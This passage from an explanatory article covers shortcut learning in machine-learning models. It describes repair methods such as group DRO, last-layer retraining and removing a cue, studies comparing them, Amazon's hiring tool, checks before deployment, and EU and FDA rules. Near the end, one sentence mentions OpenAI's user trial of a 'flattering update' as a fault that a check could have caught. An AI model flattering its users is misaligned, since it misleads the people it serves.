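Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people, mostly at start-ups and smaller companies. Only one company, the most like a large technology firm, trained several models on the same data and kept the best. A start-up that analysed videos of dogs could not afford even a second training run on the same data, whereas the manufacturer's 20 runs cost $100. It therefore could not easily tell an effect of new data from chance. Retraining on a larger dataset could lower performance unpredictably,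 so the start-up put off adding new kinds of data until users needed them.

Buyers of a finished model often lack access to its training data. A property company in the same interviews stopped using outside suppliers' models because it found them hard to inspect when something went wrong. A hospital can less easily drop a model that comes with its patient-record system. It can test the model on its own patients, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's, but it has to pay for the analysis. The sepsis model's performance varied so much between hospitals that one hospital can't rely on another's result. Without the supplier's training data, the hospital can't retrain the model to test a suspected cause, such as the antibiotic orders in Epic's first model.

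People whom the model misjudges pay for its errors but have no part in deciding whether to investigate. A manager at a small medical-diagnostics company told Hopkins and Booth that its model's blind spots were "low risk", because a bad outcome meant a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. The patient or an insurer would pay the extra $240 to $250. The same manager thought the company was safe from blind spots because its training and test data came from the same imaging devices. A test is least able to reveal that a model depends on those devices when both sets of data come from them.

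The dark-table calculation shows how this division of costs can discourage an investigation. Suppose customers return only a quarter of the defective parts and bear the $100 cost of each remaining one themselves. The manufacturer then pays $4,250 a week for the extra missed defects and still saves $2,940 on false alarms, so it loses only $1,310 a week. The investigation would take about 40 weeks to pay for itself instead of four, although the total harm has not changed.

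Customers who receive a broken part can complain, but a patient whom a hospital's system ranks too low for extra care may never learn that the programme exists. An applicant whom a bank wrongly rejects cannot prove that they would have repaid the loan. Failures that mostly harm people in these positions produce few complaints, so they can last longer before anyone pays to investigate them.

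## What repairs the model, and which earlier checks would have found the fault?

The repairs a team can use depend on how much it has learned about the bias. Some require only correct answers for cases from the place where the model is used. Others require every training case to be labeled for whether the cue was present.

### Collecting new data

The manufacturer could repair its model without suspecting the dark table, by labelling a large random sample of parts from the new plant and retraining. But only 2% of those parts are defective, so finding 1,000 defective parts would mean inspecting about 50,000, which would cost $100,000 at the prices assumed earlier. If the manufacturer knows the background is the problem, it can instead photograph 1,000 parts it already knows are defective on the light conveyor.

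*Stable but Wrong* (2026) measures how the choice of new training cases affects a repair. The starting model had learned to treat a small patch as a sign of an automobile. Adding the patch to pictures of other things changed 33.5% of its answers, and it recognised only 48.3% of automobiles. The researchers then trained it further on pictures that broke the pattern, half showing other objects with the patch and half showing automobiles without it. After this training, the patch changed about 10% of answers, and the model recognised 80.5% of automobiles. A matched set of new pictures without the patch helped much less, leaving the share of changed answers about 15 percentage points higher.

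### Reweighting groups

A team that can't collect new cases can make the rare ones it has count for more. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sorts the training cases into groups, one for each combination of label and cue. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases, but group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

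Here $n_g$ is the number of cases in group $g$. The factory has four groups, because defective and good parts each appear on both the dark table and the light conveyor. The background model has an average error rate of 5% but is wrong about every part in two groups. The surface model has a 15% error rate in each group. When the models are compared by error rate, ordinary training selects the background model and group DRO selects the surface model.

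Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that large networks complicate this because they can memorise the few exceptions. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, and the formula has nothing left to correct. The researchers therefore penalised large weights more heavily than usual or stopped training early. Accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. The method needs a group label for every training case, so the team must already know the cue and be able to recognise it in each picture.

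### Retraining the last layer

A repair that needs fewer resources retrains only the network's last layer, on a small dataset in which every group is the same size. Only that dataset needs group labels. This repair depends on the network already detecting the right feature but giving it too little weight.

Experiments in *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) suggest when retraining only the last layer is enough. Alavi retrained models on edited pictures in which the cues no longer predicted the label. One model was a bird classifier that had started from a network trained on ImageNet. Retraining its last layer raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. Another model had learned to tell cats from dogs using only biased pictures. Retraining its last layer gave only 19.0% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 71.3% for full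 retraining, because the network had never learned to represent the animal.

### Removing the cue

Sometimes the team can take the cue out of the input, as the researchers did when they blurred the pictures for their defect detector. Generative models can now also replace a background or erase a watermark. However, an edit can damage the object itself. When Alavi replaced the bird with one of the other class in 5% of the training pictures, keeping the old label, accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. (Those edits covered the background but not a second cue, a watermark. Training that covered both cues tolerated more mistakes.)

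The team can also remove the cue from the network's activations. It compares cases with and without the cue, within one class, to estimate the direction $v$ (of length 1) in which the cue shifts an activation $a$. If $z$ is the average activation of the cases without the cue, the corrected activation is

$$a' = a - v\,\big(v \cdot (a-z)\big)$$

Every case now has the same value along $v$, so the later layers can't use $v$ to tell cases apart. This method needs cue labels for a representative sample of cases. It also works badly if a dark table and a scratch shift activations in partly the same direction, since removing the effect of one then removes some of the effect of the other.

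### How well do these repairs work?

The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared five repairs under harsh conditions. Its nine training sets came from five image collections, including images of faces, tissue slides and ovarian follicles. Eight of the nine sets had only 800 training pictures, with as few as eight in the rarest group. The table shows the study's results averaged over all nine sets. "All groups" is the mean accuracy of the four groups, and "worst group" is the lowest accuracy among them.

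| Repair | What the team must supply | All groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Retraining the last layer | Group labels for a balanced set | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all cases | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Removing the cue's direction | Cue labels for a sample | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Penalising sensitivity to that direction | Cue labels for a sample | 78.9% | 60.5% |
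| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | An expert to judge altered pictures | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation alters each picture until the model changes its answer. An expert then judges whether the object's class really changed. If it did not, the team adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. This is the most attractive method for a team that has not finished its diagnosis, because no one has to identify the cue beforehand. But the "expert" in the study was a model trained on balanced data, which a team with this problem would not have. One of the study's two authors also helped develop the method. A human expert might do as well, but would have to judge several altered versions of every picture.

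The comparison is also unfair to last-layer retraining, which works best on pictures the network has not seen. The study had none to spare. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 pictures in the balanced set correctly, so it could learn little from them. On the follicles, where the balanced set had 372 pictures, last-layer retraining came second.

Missing group labels were a bigger obstacle than the choice of method. The researchers tried to get these labels by clustering heatmaps with SpRAy, but got nothing usable for four of the nine sets. In another set, only 6 of the 30 pictures that SpRAy put in one rare group belonged there. Most validation sets had just two pictures in the rarest group, so measured accuracy in that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is a poor basis for choosing between repaired models.

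Simple methods do much better when there is more data and the cue is known. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained models to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They selected the training images so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis 95% of the time, then tested the models on the collection's standard test set and on a set that reversed the pattern. One repair was oversampling, which repeats the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis until all combinations are equally common. Others split the network's features into a part for the disease and a part for sex, and penalised any statistical dependence between the two.

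| Training method | AUROC, standard test | AUROC, pattern reversed | Sex predicted from disease features | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 min |
| Oversampling | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 min |
| Penalty (distance correlation) | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 min |
| Oversampling and that penalty | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 min |
| Penalty (mutual information) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 min |

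Oversampling produced almost all of the improvement here, although the disease features still predicted sex with better than chance (50%) accuracy. On eye scans with an artificial cue, adding the distance-correlation penalty helped more, raising the AUROC on the reversed test from 0.90 to 0.98. The gains depended on a strong bias. On handwritten digits, no method helped substantially until the cue matched the label in more than 85% of cases.

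The number of exceptions probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. When training repeats the same eight pictures, the network memorises them. A team should count its exceptions before choosing a repair. If there are only a handful, collecting others is likely to help more than using a more sophisticated method.

### When one repair strengthens another cue

Both comparisons tested one known cue at a time. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a dataset with two cues. The task was to tell city cars from country cars. In training, 95% of the cars had a matching background, such as an alley for a city car or a forest road for a country car, and 95% had a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when a cue did not match. The models were repaired using group DRO with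 labels for one cue or both.

| Cue labels used | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for the background alone more than doubled the loss from a wrong object, and correcting for the object doubled the loss from a wrong background. The result in the last column still improved in every case. Li and colleagues designed a method that handles several cues at once by training a separate last layer for each. It cut the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method needs no labels for individual pictures, but the team using it must know what kinds of cue there are.

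The finding has held up, and Alavi's theory explains it. Suppose a part's surface adds 1.5 to the score for the correct answer, while the background and the lamp each add 2 if they fit the usual pattern and subtract 2 if they don't. With the wrong background and the usual lamp, the total is 1.5 − 2 + 2 = 1.5, and the model is right. If a repair removes the lamp as a cue, the lamp no longer offsets the background, so the total falls to −0.5 and the model is wrong. With both cues wrong, the same repair raises the total from −2.5 to −0.5. The repair therefore improves the worst case but lowers the score when only the background is wrong.

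Alavi proves that this pattern occurs in a simple linear model and also finds it in photographs of birds with two cues, the background and a watermark. Removing the background as a cue lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, while accuracy in the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. The loss was much larger in pictures with eight planted cues, where removing four of them cut accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only some of the other four were misleading. So if a new plant differs from the old one only in a cue that the team overlooked, a partial repair can leave the factory worse off than no repair.

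### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon had this problem with a tool for rating job applicants, which it started building in 2014. Reuters reported the case in 2018, citing people who knew the project. The models learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a club, and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon changed the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but this did not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. The models also favoured verbs such as "executed", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017 and said that recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

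A résumé contains thousands of words that men and women use at slightly different rates, so it is hard to tell from a list of removed terms which cues remain. Comparing the scores of similarly qualified men and women would have been a better test, because it doesn't require anyone to identify the cue. Even if the scores had matched, the test would not have shown whether the past decisions behind the data were worth imitating.

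### Would earlier checks have found the faults?

The judgements in this table are retrospective, and it is always easier to choose the right check once the fault is known.

| Check | Would probably have exposed | Would probably have missed | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting data by machine, site or date | Recognition of individual bearings, hospital cue in pneumonia X-rays | Dark table, costs used as a label | A record of each case's group |
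| External validation | Pooled COVID-19 X-rays, first sepsis model | Chest tubes, costs used as a label | Labelled cases from elsewhere |
| Silent running | Dark table, inputs missing from Google's live system | Costs used as a label | Labels and a later launch |
| Stress tests | Ink on skin, new resizing method | Cues nobody suspects | A few days' work per cue |
| Records of data collection | Pooled X-rays, costs used as a label | Background noise in the Alzheimer's recordings | Hours at the time, weeks afterwards |

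Splitting the data by group takes almost no extra work when the records exist, and it exposed the bearing problem without any new data. It can't help when each class comes from its own source, as in the early COVID-19 datasets, because holding out a source removes a whole class. The manufacturer could not have split its photographs by site either, because they all came from one plant.

Even a small external validation can be worthwhile. Zech and colleagues needed only 39 pneumonia cases from Indiana to see that their pooled score was too high. But external validation can fail if the new site shares the cue. The first sepsis model looked excellent even at Michigan when researchers counted every score until discharge, including scores from after doctors had acted.

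Running the model silently, with its answers recorded but not used, would have been the best value for the manufacturer. Inspectors could have checked the first 250 parts at the new plant for $500 and would have found about five defects, all of which the background model would have missed. A model that really caught 95% of defects would have about a one in three million chance of missing all five. Under the earlier assumptions, the whole failure cost $137,460. A silent trial this small reliably detects only large faults, and detecting a drop of one or two points would take thousands of labelled cases. The trial also needs an independent measure of success, which OpenAI's user trial of its flattering update lacked.

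Stress tests need little data, and the one for surgical ink used only 130 skin lesions. But somebody has to think of the cue to test for. Nobody would have thought to test for goblins, although routinely comparing word frequencies between one model and the next might have flagged them.

Checking records takes the least work of any check when people keep them from the start. A table of diagnoses by hospital would have shown, before anyone trained a model, that pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH. Writing down what each label measures would at least have led people to ask whether medical costs stand for medical need. One line recording where people photographed each part would have been enough to reveal the dark table problem, provided somebody compared it with the labels.

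### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some of these checks for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Article 10 requires providers to document where their data came from, examine it for biases and gaps, and ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must also reflect the setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. The dark-table photographs would fail that condition, though a parts-inspection system would not usually count as high-risk. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life.

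As adopted, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to those in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028. Providers can check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to them.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical AI systems as devices. A retrained model may count as a changed device, so a repair can require a new review. To avoid this, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes its planned updates, how it will test them and what risks they carry. The FDA can then authorise the updates in advance. The agency issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and its draft guidance from January 2025 also recommends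 plans for monitoring performance after release. FDA guidance contains recommendations and is not itself binding.
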